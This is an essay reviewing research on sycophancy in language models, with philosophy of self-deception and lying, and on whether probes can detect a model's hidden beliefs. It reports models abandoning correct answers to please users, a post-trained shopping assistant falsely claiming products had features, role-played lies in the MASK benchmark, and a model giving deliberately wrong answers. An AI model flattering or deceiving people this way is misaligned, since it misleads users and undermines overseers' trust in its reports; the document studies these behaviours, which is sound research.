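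A modest amount of evidence should also change a model's answer when the model is nearly undecided, but not when it strongly favours one answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models fill in a blank in a sentence 100 times to find out which words each one favoured. They then offered a choice of words and listed the answers of up to ten invented participants. When ten participants agreed on a word that the model had sometimes chosen itself, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often. When they agreed on a word with a very different meaning, the model hardly ever followed them. A model that weighs evidence would behave this way, but so would one that conforms whenever it gives up little by doing so.

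Opus 5 adopted suggestions far less often than Sonnet 5 did, whether they came from users or from trustworthy sources, which also fits ordinary revision. But Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, with and without measures against sycophancy. With these measures, the adoption rates for the two kinds of source fell together, and the correlation between the drops was 0.87 in the four frontier models and 0.90 in two open ones.

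Instructions against sycophancy can also make a model less likely to answer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, instructions to judge independently improved Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points when users stated false beliefs. The same instructions didn't improve the accuracy of DeepSeek or Doubao, which often switched from a correct answer to "Uncertain" when answering without reasoning.

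### Who will see the answer

People who agree only to please someone should agree less when that person will never hear what they say. Shapira and colleagues therefore told the four frontier models either that the user would see their answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both.

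Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same result. To rule this out, the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer, and added a second task to some of the questions. In one version, "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way, so the best choice depended on the audience. In other versions "SAFE" was always better, which would expose a model that chose "RELAY" whenever the user would receive the response. These checks confirmed that the models understood who the audience was and used that information when it affected the best choice.

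The result is evidence against the idea that these models work out in each conversation how to win the user's approval, but much weaker evidence against the idea that training has given them a fixed habit of agreeing. Such a habit could persist unseen, just as someone who has spent years in customer service may remain agreeable in an anonymous survey. The models also read in both conditions that the user's approval wouldn't affect their score, so the experiment shows only that being seen made little difference when they had nothing to gain from approval.

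An audience does affect models in other settings. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models play a participant in a meeting about whether to display an apple or a banana. They told each model that it privately preferred one fruit and that other participants preferred the other. Four models voted with the other participants more often in a public ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot, but it conformed much more when the vote would count in its performance review.

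Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others because the others might be right, from normative influence, where they do it to be accepted or avoid conflict. The choice of fruit had no correct answer, so the models had no fact to revise, and giving way was reasonable for a participant. The two experiments are compatible if an audience affects models' answers on matters of taste but not on factual questions where only correctness counts. They would be harder to reconcile if an audience also affected answers to factual questions when the user's approval mattered, which neither experiment tested.

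### Firm and loose answers

A weakly supported remark should change a loosely held answer more easily than a firmly held one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure this by separating how firmly a model holds an answer from how hard a claim pushes against it. In the Canberra example, let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities before the remark and $p_s$ its probabilities afterwards. The push is

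$$\text{push}=\ln\frac{p_0(\text{Canberra})}{p_0(\text{Sydney})}-\ln\frac{p_s(\text{Canberra})}{p_s(\text{Sydney})}$$

The first term is Canberra's lead over Sydney, and the model switches to Sydney only if the push is at least as large as that lead. In the worked example the lead was ln 19, or 2.94, and a remark from a user who is right 80% of the time should have produced a push of ln 4, or 1.39. The push should be the same size however sure the model is.

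The researchers tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some without any post-training. When the user's claim came with the question, the models behaved roughly as they should. How far the claim pushed the models differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the answers' leads over the alternatives varied much more, so firmly held answers usually survived. Even the models without post-training gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong.

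Post-trained models changed their answers much more often when the user said "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered. They switched to the user's wrong option on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52% when the claim came with the question. In this setting, most models were little or no less likely to change their firmer answers. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen 2.5 was an exception and gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

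Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than an update on evidence, and it is the strongest behavioural evidence against the ordinary-revision account. Disagreement from someone who has seen the model's answer may deserve a little more weight than an opinion offered beforehand, but the user would have to be almost infallible to justify overturning the firmest answers. The models were small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning, so larger models may behave better. Shapira and colleagues found that the frontier models they tested distinguished better sources from worse ones in follow-up messages, but didn't compare firmly held answers with loosely held ones.

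### Weights that support both kinds of revision

A model could respond similarly to users and textbooks while using separate mechanisms for each. To test this, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights that support sycophancy to zero in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and checked whether other kinds of revision suffered. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and these models have billions of them.

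For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples in which it had abandoned a correct answer after an unsupported remark from the user. They measured how unlikely each sycophantic response was by its loss $\ell$, the negative logarithm of its probability. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta\ell\approx -w\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}$$

For example, if $w$ is 0.02 and the slope $\partial\ell/\partial w$ is −3, the loss rises by 0.06 and the response becomes about 6% less likely. The weight's pruning score is the average change over the 512 examples, and a high score means that removing the weight should reduce sycophancy.

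A second score measures how much removing a weight would disturb ordinary behaviour, using neutral factual questions and general instructions. The researchers protected the weights with the highest second scores, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest first scores. None of the examples used to choose these weights included a claim from an expert or a textbook, or a correct suggestion from anyone. The formula scores each weight separately, so its estimates could be wrong when 1,000 are removed together. The researchers therefore measured the results by running the altered models.

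On new questions with the same kinds of remarks, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen gave in 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Sycophancy also fell with new wordings and on a dataset that the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model made almost no difference. The altered models did about as well as before on most reading, knowledge and programming tasks. They could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't lost the general ability to use what they read.

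But the models had also become less responsive to good corrections. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source raised that answer's log-odds by 6.14 before the change and by 2.86 after it. In Qwen the figure fell from 24.86 to 18.72. Llama's response to these corrections fell by a larger proportion than its response to users' wrong claims, while Qwen's fell by a smaller proportion.

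The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. Of the 1,000 weights, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. When they reran the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy, 70% and 85% were the same. A selection based on plain factual recall shared only about 1%.

So the two behaviours share some of the selected weights, but most differ. The shared weights may not all be involved in judging evidence. In both sets of examples, a sentence in the prompt usually pointed towards or away from a particular option, and some of the shared weights might simply respond to that. A control in which the prompt mentions an option without endorsing it would help to settle this.

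Ma and colleagues found a similar connection by training models to keep correct answers under pressure. In three of their four models, the training reduced yielding on all four datasets, but on three of the datasets it also made the model worse at using evidence on at least one measure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 yielded 33 percentage points less often but also corrected itself about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence sometimes improved both, so the two behaviours can be at least partly separated.

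They also identified the 50 neurons, or small processing units, that contributed most to each behaviour. On one dataset, the two lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Some of this overlap may be an artefact. The researchers compared each conversation with one that had no follow-up message, so neurons that respond to any follow-up could appear on both lists.

Flattery seems to have a different source. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, zeroing the weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive approval of their conduct. The average positivity of feedback barely changed in Llama and rose slightly in Qwen. Even if models agree about Sydney because they trust users too much, that trust wouldn't explain why they praise a bad poem.

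### Influence without evidence

The four frontier models followed users more often than they followed neutral third parties, such as a friend who had picked the same option. This could be reasonable, because a friend's opinion reaches the model second-hand, and models may have learned in training that what users tell them is usually true. But Atwell and colleagues found the same preference for users, and a trained tendency to agree with users would also produce it.

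A model's giving in to a user's wishes is harder to explain as a response to evidence. In some of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the user said "I really want the answer to be B" or "I'd be pleased if you said B". Neither remark gives the model any reason to think that B is correct. Yet before the researchers altered it, Qwen gave in to these wishes on 73.6% of questions, compared with 51.3% when the user simply expressed belief or doubt. Llama gave in about equally often to both. Zeroing the weights also reduced the effect of wishes, so the mechanism they belong to can't respond only to evidence.

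Models sometimes move towards an answer when the prompt expresses neither a wish nor an opinion about it. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is true whatever the answer is. It pushed models towards B at least half as strongly, and at most as strongly, as a professor's statement that the answer was B. A claim from a stranger who is almost always wrong also pushed models towards the option it named, even though the stranger's record was a reason to avoid that option. Some of what looks like revision may therefore come simply from having seen an answer mentioned.

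## The case that there is no settled belief

If a model's answer changes because someone mentioned another city, neither answer may have expressed a settled belief.

### What a settled belief would require

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, treats beliefs much like personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and feel in certain ways, whatever produces those dispositions, and he thinks the same goes for believing something. Some of the dispositions are conscious experiences, which language models may not have, so he uses "belief*" for the pattern without the experiences. A model would have a belief* that Canberra is Australia's capital if it:

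- consistently said so when asked directly;
- often said so, or something that fits with it, when the fact mattered to another answer;
- rarely denied it or claimed not to know;
- commonly drew the obvious conclusions from it;
- kept these dispositions fairly stable unless it met new evidence against the claim.

Models from early 2025 often failed this test. When Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed the elements in order, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he found models very stable on the fact that Paris is the capital of France. He says the practical difficulty is working out where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins.

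A strong model's answers about Canberra are probably as stable as its answers about Paris, at least until a user disagrees. If the model then changes its answer, the change is compatible with its having had a belief*, provided the user's remark counts as evidence. Otherwise, the change suggests that the model's dispositions were never stable enough to amount to a belief*.

### Self-deceivers who don't believe the falsehood

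Some philosophers deny that self-deceivers believe the claim they want to be true. In *Self-Deception as Pretense* (2007), Tamar Gendler proposes that they imagine or make believe that it is true, often while believing that it isn't. The pretence feels vivid and guides much of what they do, as a belief normally would. In Porcher's reconstruction (*Is Self-Deception Pretense?*, 2014), Gendler argues that self-deception can't produce belief because belief aims at truth and self-deception doesn't.

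Porcher replies that this confuses a belief with the process that forms it. A biased process can still produce a belief. Otherwise, people who overrate their driving wouldn't believe they drive well. He also doubts that pretence can explain what self-deceivers do. Someone who imagines having won the lottery might browse property websites for fun, but only someone who believed it would pay a deposit and quit their job.

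A model pretending in this sense would treat the conversation as a world in which Sydney is the capital. It might place the parliament there, even in reasoning the user never sees, but stop pretending when asked to spend the user's money on a flight. A liar would have less reason to use the false claim in hidden reasoning.

Robert Audi's self-deceiver does not believe the claim but is disposed to avow it sincerely, to himself or to others. Porcher objects that this explains what self-deceivers say but not what they do, and they often act on their self-deceptions. The objection has less force for a chatbot, which does little except produce text. Smith and colleagues point out that in a plain conversation, a model's actions and its statements are hard to tell apart. Testing Audi's account would require a model that can also act, for example by booking flights. If the account fits, the model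 would keep naming Sydney as Australia's capital however the user words the question, but would keep booking flights to Canberra when asked for a flight to the capital.

For Funkhouser and Fernández, self-deceived people are wrong about what they believe. In *Do the self-deceived get what they want?* (2005), Funkhouser argues that such people want to believe the welcome claim but fail to. A model in this state would name Sydney as Australia's capital when asked for its opinion. It would also predict that it would book a flight to Sydney for someone visiting the parliament, but would then book one to Canberra. The wrong prediction would suggest that the model was wrong about its own belief, although a liar might make the same prediction to keep its story consistent.

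These three accounts usually leave the true belief in place, so the remedy would be much the same as for a lying model.

### Between believing and not believing

Other accounts leave it unsettled whether the person believes either claim. According to Schwitzgebel's *In Between* (2001), it is sometimes not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't. He later gave the example of Juliet, a white academic who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay than when another student does. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes such people as in between believing and not believing.

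Porcher applies the idea to self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommends describing how self-deceivers' dispositions differ from those of a typical believer, instead of asking which belief they have. Sophie Archer also thinks that self-deceivers don't need to hold either belief, but she denies that their state is indeterminate. In her view, ordinary attitudes such as hope, suspicion and anxiety are enough to explain self-deception.

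A model with no settled belief about the capital of Australia might tell the user that it is Sydney, say that the parliament sits in Canberra, and place the foreign embassies sometimes in Sydney and sometimes in Canberra. Once we had described these answers, there would be no further fact about which city the model really believed to be the capital.

Chan and Rowbottom think that self-deceivers' degrees of belief shift. In their example, a husband's confidence in his wife's fidelity collapses when he finds evidence against it. The evidence reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, so he dwells on signs of her love, and his confidence rises higher than the evidence warrants. A model's confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital might similarly drop after the user's remark and recover when the user mentions the parliament. The model would have a definite degree of belief at each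 moment, but not a lasting one.

Schwitzgebel objects that the shifting view leaves unclear what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn, not thinking about race. It also seems possible for her to have a racist reaction while sincerely judging that the races are equal. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, answers that only certain triggers need to cause a shift, so Juliet's degree of belief may be steady while she mows. He also thinks that people can be wrong about their own degrees of belief, and that very fast shifts would be hard to distinguish from an odd but stable set of dispositions. Asking people what they believe may itself change their beliefs.

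The last problem is less serious with models, because a researcher can copy a conversation and ask each copy a different question, so that no question affects the answer to another. A question can still affect its own answer. If all the answers fit one probability for Canberra, the shifting view looks more plausible, but if they conflict, the model looks more like an in-between believer.

### When the falsehood belongs to a character

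Language models readily play characters, and Smith and colleagues argue that this makes some apparent lies hard to interpret. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. An incident has occurred that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that it was, but its reply also described the agent's rigid posture and professional calm, as a short story would.

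Most of the Google models the researchers tested rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less realistic than prompts written by real developers. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote a MASK prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety research. The question may have prompted an inference that the model had not made while playing the part. Still, when the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always dropped the character. Whether replies given in character should count as lies is disputed.

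Telling Gemini to stop role-playing no longer worked when a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, identified it as Qwen, another company's model. The researchers could get it to say that it was Gemini only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or with contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards. But when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, or to be an obviously fictional character, it gave up the role easily.

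Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain version probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. A test that compared its answers with and without the prompt would then wrongly report a lie.

They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, and rejected this because an instruction to "pretend" had a different effect. That evidence isn't quite conclusive, because permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend, but a model told that it *is* Qwen may not treat that as role-play. However, the White House prompt also used the words "You are", and models easily dropped their MASK characters. Plausibility may explain the difference, since Gemini and the other models rated the Qwen prompts as much more realistic than the MASK ones.

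A model has few clues about which company trained it, but its training data contains plenty of evidence that Canberra is Australia's capital. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence of how a model treats an obscure fact than of how it treats a well-documented one. Smith and colleagues mention a similar pattern in models trained on invented documents, in which implausible claims are less likely to become beliefs.

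Role-play also explains the Canberra case less well than the White House one. Nobody has set up a story, and the user who mentions Sydney expects a factual answer. The model might still treat the remark as a cue to play along, but the user couldn't tell that the answer was fiction.

### Reflex and strategy

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as camouflage. Conditioned deception is a response to the situation that requires no thought about anyone's beliefs. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden, simply because whining has got it outside before. Tactical deception is done because of its expected effect on somebody's mind, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold. They reserve "strategic deception" for this last kind.

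We could test whether a dog is whining out of habit or trying to make its owner believe something by watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit. The same is probably true of a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, since it seems to be producing a trained response without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

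A conditioned response doesn't require a belief about the subject. A model that has learned to answer "yes, you're right" to confident users could give that answer to a claim about Australia's capital without using anything it knows about Australia. Smith and colleagues add that a model trained to give a wrong answer after some trigger may know that the answer is false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

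Even a deliberate false answer needn't be an attempt to deceive. In one test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. The researchers suggest that this came from a conflict between refusing and following the format, since a model trying to fool the user would not have explained itself. They concede that Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to suppress the explanation.

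### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to conceal it, from bullshitters, who choose their words for effect and don't care whether they are true or false.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the idea to chatbots. According to *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), they call speech "soft" bullshit if it is merely indifferent to truth, and "hard" bullshit if it is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that any system whose reward ignores truth is already bullshitting, even if no one is there to do it.

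This argument infers too much about the trained model from how it was trained. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but, as Smith and colleagues note, we don't expect animals to think about their genetic fitness. A reward that doesn't depend on truth could likewise produce a model that tracks truth, if doing so helped it earn the reward.

Liang and colleagues measure indifference in the model itself. For each statement, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model gives to its being true, using a multiple-choice question, and record whether the model claims that it is true. Their Bullshit Index is

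$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average $p$ of the statements the model calls true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it calls false, $\sigma_p$ is the spread of $p$, and $q$ is the share of statements the model calls true. The index is near 0 when the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs and near 1 when they hardly depend on them.

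Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others 0.1. It calls the first five true, along with three of the others because users believe them. Then $\mu_1$ is 0.6, $\mu_0$ is 0.1, $\sigma_p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.8, so $r$ and the index are both 0.5.

The index would be the same if the model had knowingly lied about those three statements. Liang and colleagues identify lying with a correlation near −1, where the model consistently says the opposite of what it believes. But people usually lie only when it suits them, and a model that lies this way can get a high score for indifference.

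The researchers also tested a model as a shopping assistant. The user wanted a certain feature, and the researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared a Llama model with 8 billion parameters before and after post-training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
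| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that training had made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about the truth, because the model's beliefs, measured separately, hadn't deteriorated in the same way. If so, the experiment is evidence of indifference but not of missing beliefs. The indifference was also incomplete, since the trained model was still less likely to claim that a product had the feature when it knew the product lacked it.

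One can object that a model with a usable truth signal isn't simply indifferent to the truth. It names Canberra as Australia's capital whenever the question is neutral, so its information about Australia normally affects what it says. A defender of the bullshit account can reply that a speaker can know the truth and still be indifferent to it, because indifference is about what controls speech. A salesman may know every fault in a car and still choose his words only for their effect. A probe might find a truth signal that has no influence on the model's answer, or one that reverses during the conversation.

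The reply is sound, but it limits the indifference to cases where the user has expressed an opinion. Until then, what the model says follows the truth. We might still distinguish this indifference from lying by looking at the rest of the answer. A liar who wanted the user to keep believing that Sydney is the capital would avoid mentioning that the parliament is in Canberra, while an indifferent speaker might well mention it in the next sentence.

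### A finding or a refusal to answer

When a model's answers conflict, it can be too easy to conclude that it has no settled belief. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against inferring too much from such failures. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on other instructors' tests. Her failures give the tutor reason to doubt that she understands arithmetic only if nothing else explains them equally well. Models have struggled to count the letter r in "strawberry", for example, because they receive the word in fragments rather than as separate letters.

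People also fail to use what they believe. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. They miss the false assumption in the question, and a model that agrees about Sydney may have missed a false assumption too.

Someone can have a definite belief even if its details are vague. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone says that he left his keycard at home. There may be no answer to whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but he clearly believes it is at home.

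The claim that a model has no settled belief is informative only if it rules something out. If it is true, the model's answers should vary with trivial changes in wording, even when nobody has suggested an answer, and its answers to related questions should be inconsistent. Stable, consistent answers would count against the claim, but if they came from conversations where nobody had suggested an answer, they would count against it only for such conversations.

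Evidence from the conversation in which the user mentions Sydney would be more direct. The no-belief account would be convincing if the model mixed the two cities without a pattern when it dealt with the parliament, the embassies and the flights, and still did so when the researcher repeated the test. Consistent reliance on either city would count against the account.

A model may well have settled beliefs about some facts and not others. It could have one about Australia's capital, for example, but none about which branch of the military Bruce Darnell served in. An average rate of sycophancy over thousands of questions would combine both kinds of case, and no single description would fit them all.

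## What a probe for a hidden belief assumes

A researcher who thinks a model has a settled belief about Australia's capital might use a probe to look for that belief while the model agrees with a user that it's Sydney. She can do this without accepting the two-belief account of self-deception, because she only has to suppose that the model may still believe the capital is Canberra. A probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones can't show whether the model also believes what it tells the user.

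### From a reading to a belief

Suppose the model is about to agree with the user, and a probe gives "The capital of Australia is Sydney" a 4% chance of being true. To conclude that the model believes the statement is false, the researcher has to take five steps:

1. The activations contain something that marks the statement as false. *Assumption:* the probe still works when a user has just claimed the opposite, although she trained it on plain statements.
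2. What the probe picks up is falsity. *Assumption:* it isn't responding to something that usually goes with falsity, such as being rare in the model's training text.
3. The model represents the statement as false. *Assumption:* the model has put the relevant information together itself, and the probe hasn't done so from clues the model never combined.
4. This representation guides what the model says and does. *Assumption:* later layers use it in this conversation, and not only when the question is neutral.
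5. The model believes that the statement is false. *Assumption:* a state that represents and guides in this way is a belief, even if the model can't report it.

The probe that identified authors' genders 74% of the time may have failed at the third step. The fifth step is partly a matter of definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a purely behavioural standard, similar to Schwitzgebel's, under which a probe reading matters only if it helps predict what the model will say.

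The 4% is the probability that the probe assigns given the activations, so it isn't the model's own degree of belief either. Similarly, a doctor's 96% confidence from an X-ray that a bone is broken doesn't measure how badly it is broken.

### One belief or two

Even if all five assumptions hold, the reading fits a lie as well as it fits self-deception, because a self-deceiver with two beliefs knows the truth too. Bayes' rule shows how little the reading adds. If $r$ is the low score together with the false answer, then

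$$\frac{P(\text{lie}\mid r)}{P(\text{self-deception}\mid r)}=\frac{P(r\mid\text{lie})}{P(r\mid\text{self-deception})}\times\frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{self-deception})}$$

Lying and self-deception both predict that a model will give a false answer while still holding the true belief. If they predict this equally strongly, the first fraction on the right is 1, and a researcher who thought lying was four times as likely as self-deception should still think so after seeing the probe's result. The probe's score might be less extreme in a self-deceiving model, because the false belief could interfere with it, but to use that difference we would have to know how a model stores two conflicting beliefs.

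Only evidence that the answer is sincere can separate the two accounts. A second probe, trained to detect lies, might provide it, depending on how researchers labelled its training examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained such probes on a dataset called Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got wrong something it otherwise gets right. These replies probably are lies, but a dataset labelled this way has no examples of sincere self-deception for comparison. If the probe found no lie in the Canberra case, the model might be sincere, or it might be lying in a way that the probe's training data didn't include. The paper tests its probes on other types of lie to see how serious this second problem is.

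### The voice-recognition study

Psychologists tried to detect hidden beliefs in people long before anyone probed a language model. In *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (1979), Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim proposed four conditions as necessary and sufficient for self-deception, then looked for evidence of each in people who misidentified recorded voices.

| Condition | Evidence in the study |
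|---|---|
| The person holds two contradictory beliefs | She says a voice isn't hers, but her body reacts as if she recognised it |
| She holds them at the same time | The researchers measured the reaction while she gave her answer |
| She is unaware of one of them | Direct and indirect measures suggested that participants didn't know they had made errors |
| A motive determines which one she is unaware of | Correlations in the first experiment, and a manipulation of motive in the second |

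The main bodily measure was the galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Some participants denied that a recording was of their own voice while showing the kind of skin response that usually accompanies recognition. Gur and Sackeim took the denial as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of its opposite.

Each experiment had 60 undergraduates. In the second, the researchers first had participants experience either success or failure. As predicted, those who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often.

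Mele doubts that the skin response shows a belief. It might be sub-doxastic, meaning that the listener is sensitive to the voice without believing anything about whose it is. Her skin may respond to a weaker match than recognition requires. For example, we could score the match between a recording and her memory of her own voice from 0 to 100. If her skin responds to scores above 30 but she recognises the voice only above 60, a recording that scores 45 will produce a skin response although she doesn't believe, even unconsciously, that the voice is hers.

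William Douglas and Keith Gibbins found a second problem in 1983, when they got similar results with the voices of people's acquaintances. A person who doesn't identify a friend's voice as her own isn't contradicting herself. So even if the skin response does show a belief, she may believe only that the voice is familiar, and she can believe that while also believing it is someone else's. Gibbins and Douglas add in *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), their reply to Sackeim and Gur, that the evidence about motives could have other explanations.

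According to Mele, Sackeim accepted in 1988 that the skin response might not show a belief. But in *Flavors of self-deception*, Sackeim and Gur (1997) complain that Mele seems to allow only people's own reports as evidence of their beliefs. They say this would make their kind of self-deception impossible to test, since nobody can report a belief she is unaware of, and would conflict with decades of research on lie detection. Mele answers that actions and bodily measures can be evidence of belief, and that he objects only to their particular tests and the conclusions they drew. His answer seems right, and it applies to probes too. We can accept that activations are sometimes good evidence of belief and still doubt that a particular reading shows one.

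In a commentary on Mele's article, Gibbins suggests that doubt removes the puzzle of how someone can hold two contradictory beliefs, since people hold most beliefs with less than full confidence. A participant who thought there was a 40% chance that the voice was hers would say it wasn't, but might still show a skin response because she thought it could be. She would have a single uncertain opinion, and so could a model that agreed with the user while still giving Canberra a 40% chance.

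### How far the comparison goes

In both the voice study and a probing experiment, researchers compare what a subject says with an internal sign that the subject doesn't choose to give. They learn what the sign means from ordinary cases and then use it to interpret a disputed one.

| | Voice study | Probing a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the subject says | "That isn't my voice" | "The capital is Sydney" |
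| Internal sign | A skin response | A low score for the statement about Sydney |
| Why the sign may not show a belief | The skin may respond to a weaker match than recognition requires | The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use |
| What else the sign may reflect | A familiar voice | A familiar or widely accepted statement |

The last row suggests a control like Douglas and Gibbins's. A researcher could test the probe on obscure truths and common mistakes, so that truth is no longer correlated with familiarity. The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia would be a good item because so many people believe it.

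In some ways a probe is a better instrument than a skin-response test. A researcher can't tell from a skin response what caused it, but with a probe she can score any statement and check whether the results fit together. For example, she can score the claims that the capital is Sydney, that it is Melbourne, and that the parliament sits in Canberra. She can also test the fourth step directly by altering the model's activations, because they are part of the process that produces its answer. A skin response is a side effect, so stopping it wouldn't be expected to change what the participant says. The researcher can also restart the model from exactly the same state as often as she likes.

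However, a probe learns from labels that its trainer supplies, whereas nobody trained the participants' skin to respond to the right voices. With enough examples and parameters, a probe may learn to work out the answer itself from information in the activations, so its success can partly reflect what the trainer knows.

The evidence for self-deception is also weak at different points in the two cases. The participants in the voice study were probably sincere in their denials, since they had no obvious reason to lie and Gur and Sackeim checked whether they were aware of their mistakes, but it was doubtful whether they had the hidden belief. In the Canberra case, neutral conversations give us good evidence that the model knows the right answer, but we have very little evidence that it is sincere when it says Sydney. A probe therefore adds evidence about the true belief, which is already well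 supported, and none about sincerity.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

One way to keep the trainer's knowledge out of a probe is to train it without telling it which statements are true. Collin Burns and three colleagues tried this in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they recorded the activations for the question followed by "yes", $x^+$, and for the question followed by "no", $x^-$. They then fitted a probe $p$ to minimise

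$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability of 0.5. A probe that gives "yes" 0.95 and "no" 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

But a probe that reverses every verdict, giving "yes" 0.05 and "no" 0.95, also has a loss of 0.0025, so the formula alone can't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe could also get a low loss by tracking something other than truth, because many other properties belong to exactly one of two opposite answers. For example, a user who thinks that the capital is Sydney would agree with "yes" to the question "Is it Sydney?" and disagree with "no", so a probe could score well by tracking the user's opinion.

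Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this kind of objection in an earlier critique, which they summarise in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Their examples of properties that could be mistaken for truth include being true and easy to verify, and being believed by most Westerners. They also found that Burns and colleagues' method was unreliable on sentences rephrased with negation.

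Supervised probes had similar trouble. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained theirs on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but not on negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of this kind on negated statements of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though the probes had also trained on some other negated sentences. The probes may have learned to detect whether words such as "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, which they do even in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France".

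### What a truth signal needs to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their four standards partly in response to these failures. A truth signal can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, so it can be more or less like a belief.

The accuracy standard applies to subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, since those beliefs should help explain why it performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger's language. We have to start by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but we don't have to assume this about quantum computing.

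This makes it difficult to train a probe on conversations like the Canberra case, where the model's belief is in dispute. If a researcher included many such conversations and labelled the user's claim false in all of them, the probe might learn to detect whether a claim is true rather than whether the model believes it. It would then label the user's claim false even when the model had sincerely changed its mind and accepted it.

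To be coherent, the representation must treat equivalent sentences alike, assign opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation, and extend to combinations of sentences. A method that applies to "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also apply to the two joined by "and". If the representation comes in degrees, they should roughly obey the laws of probability.

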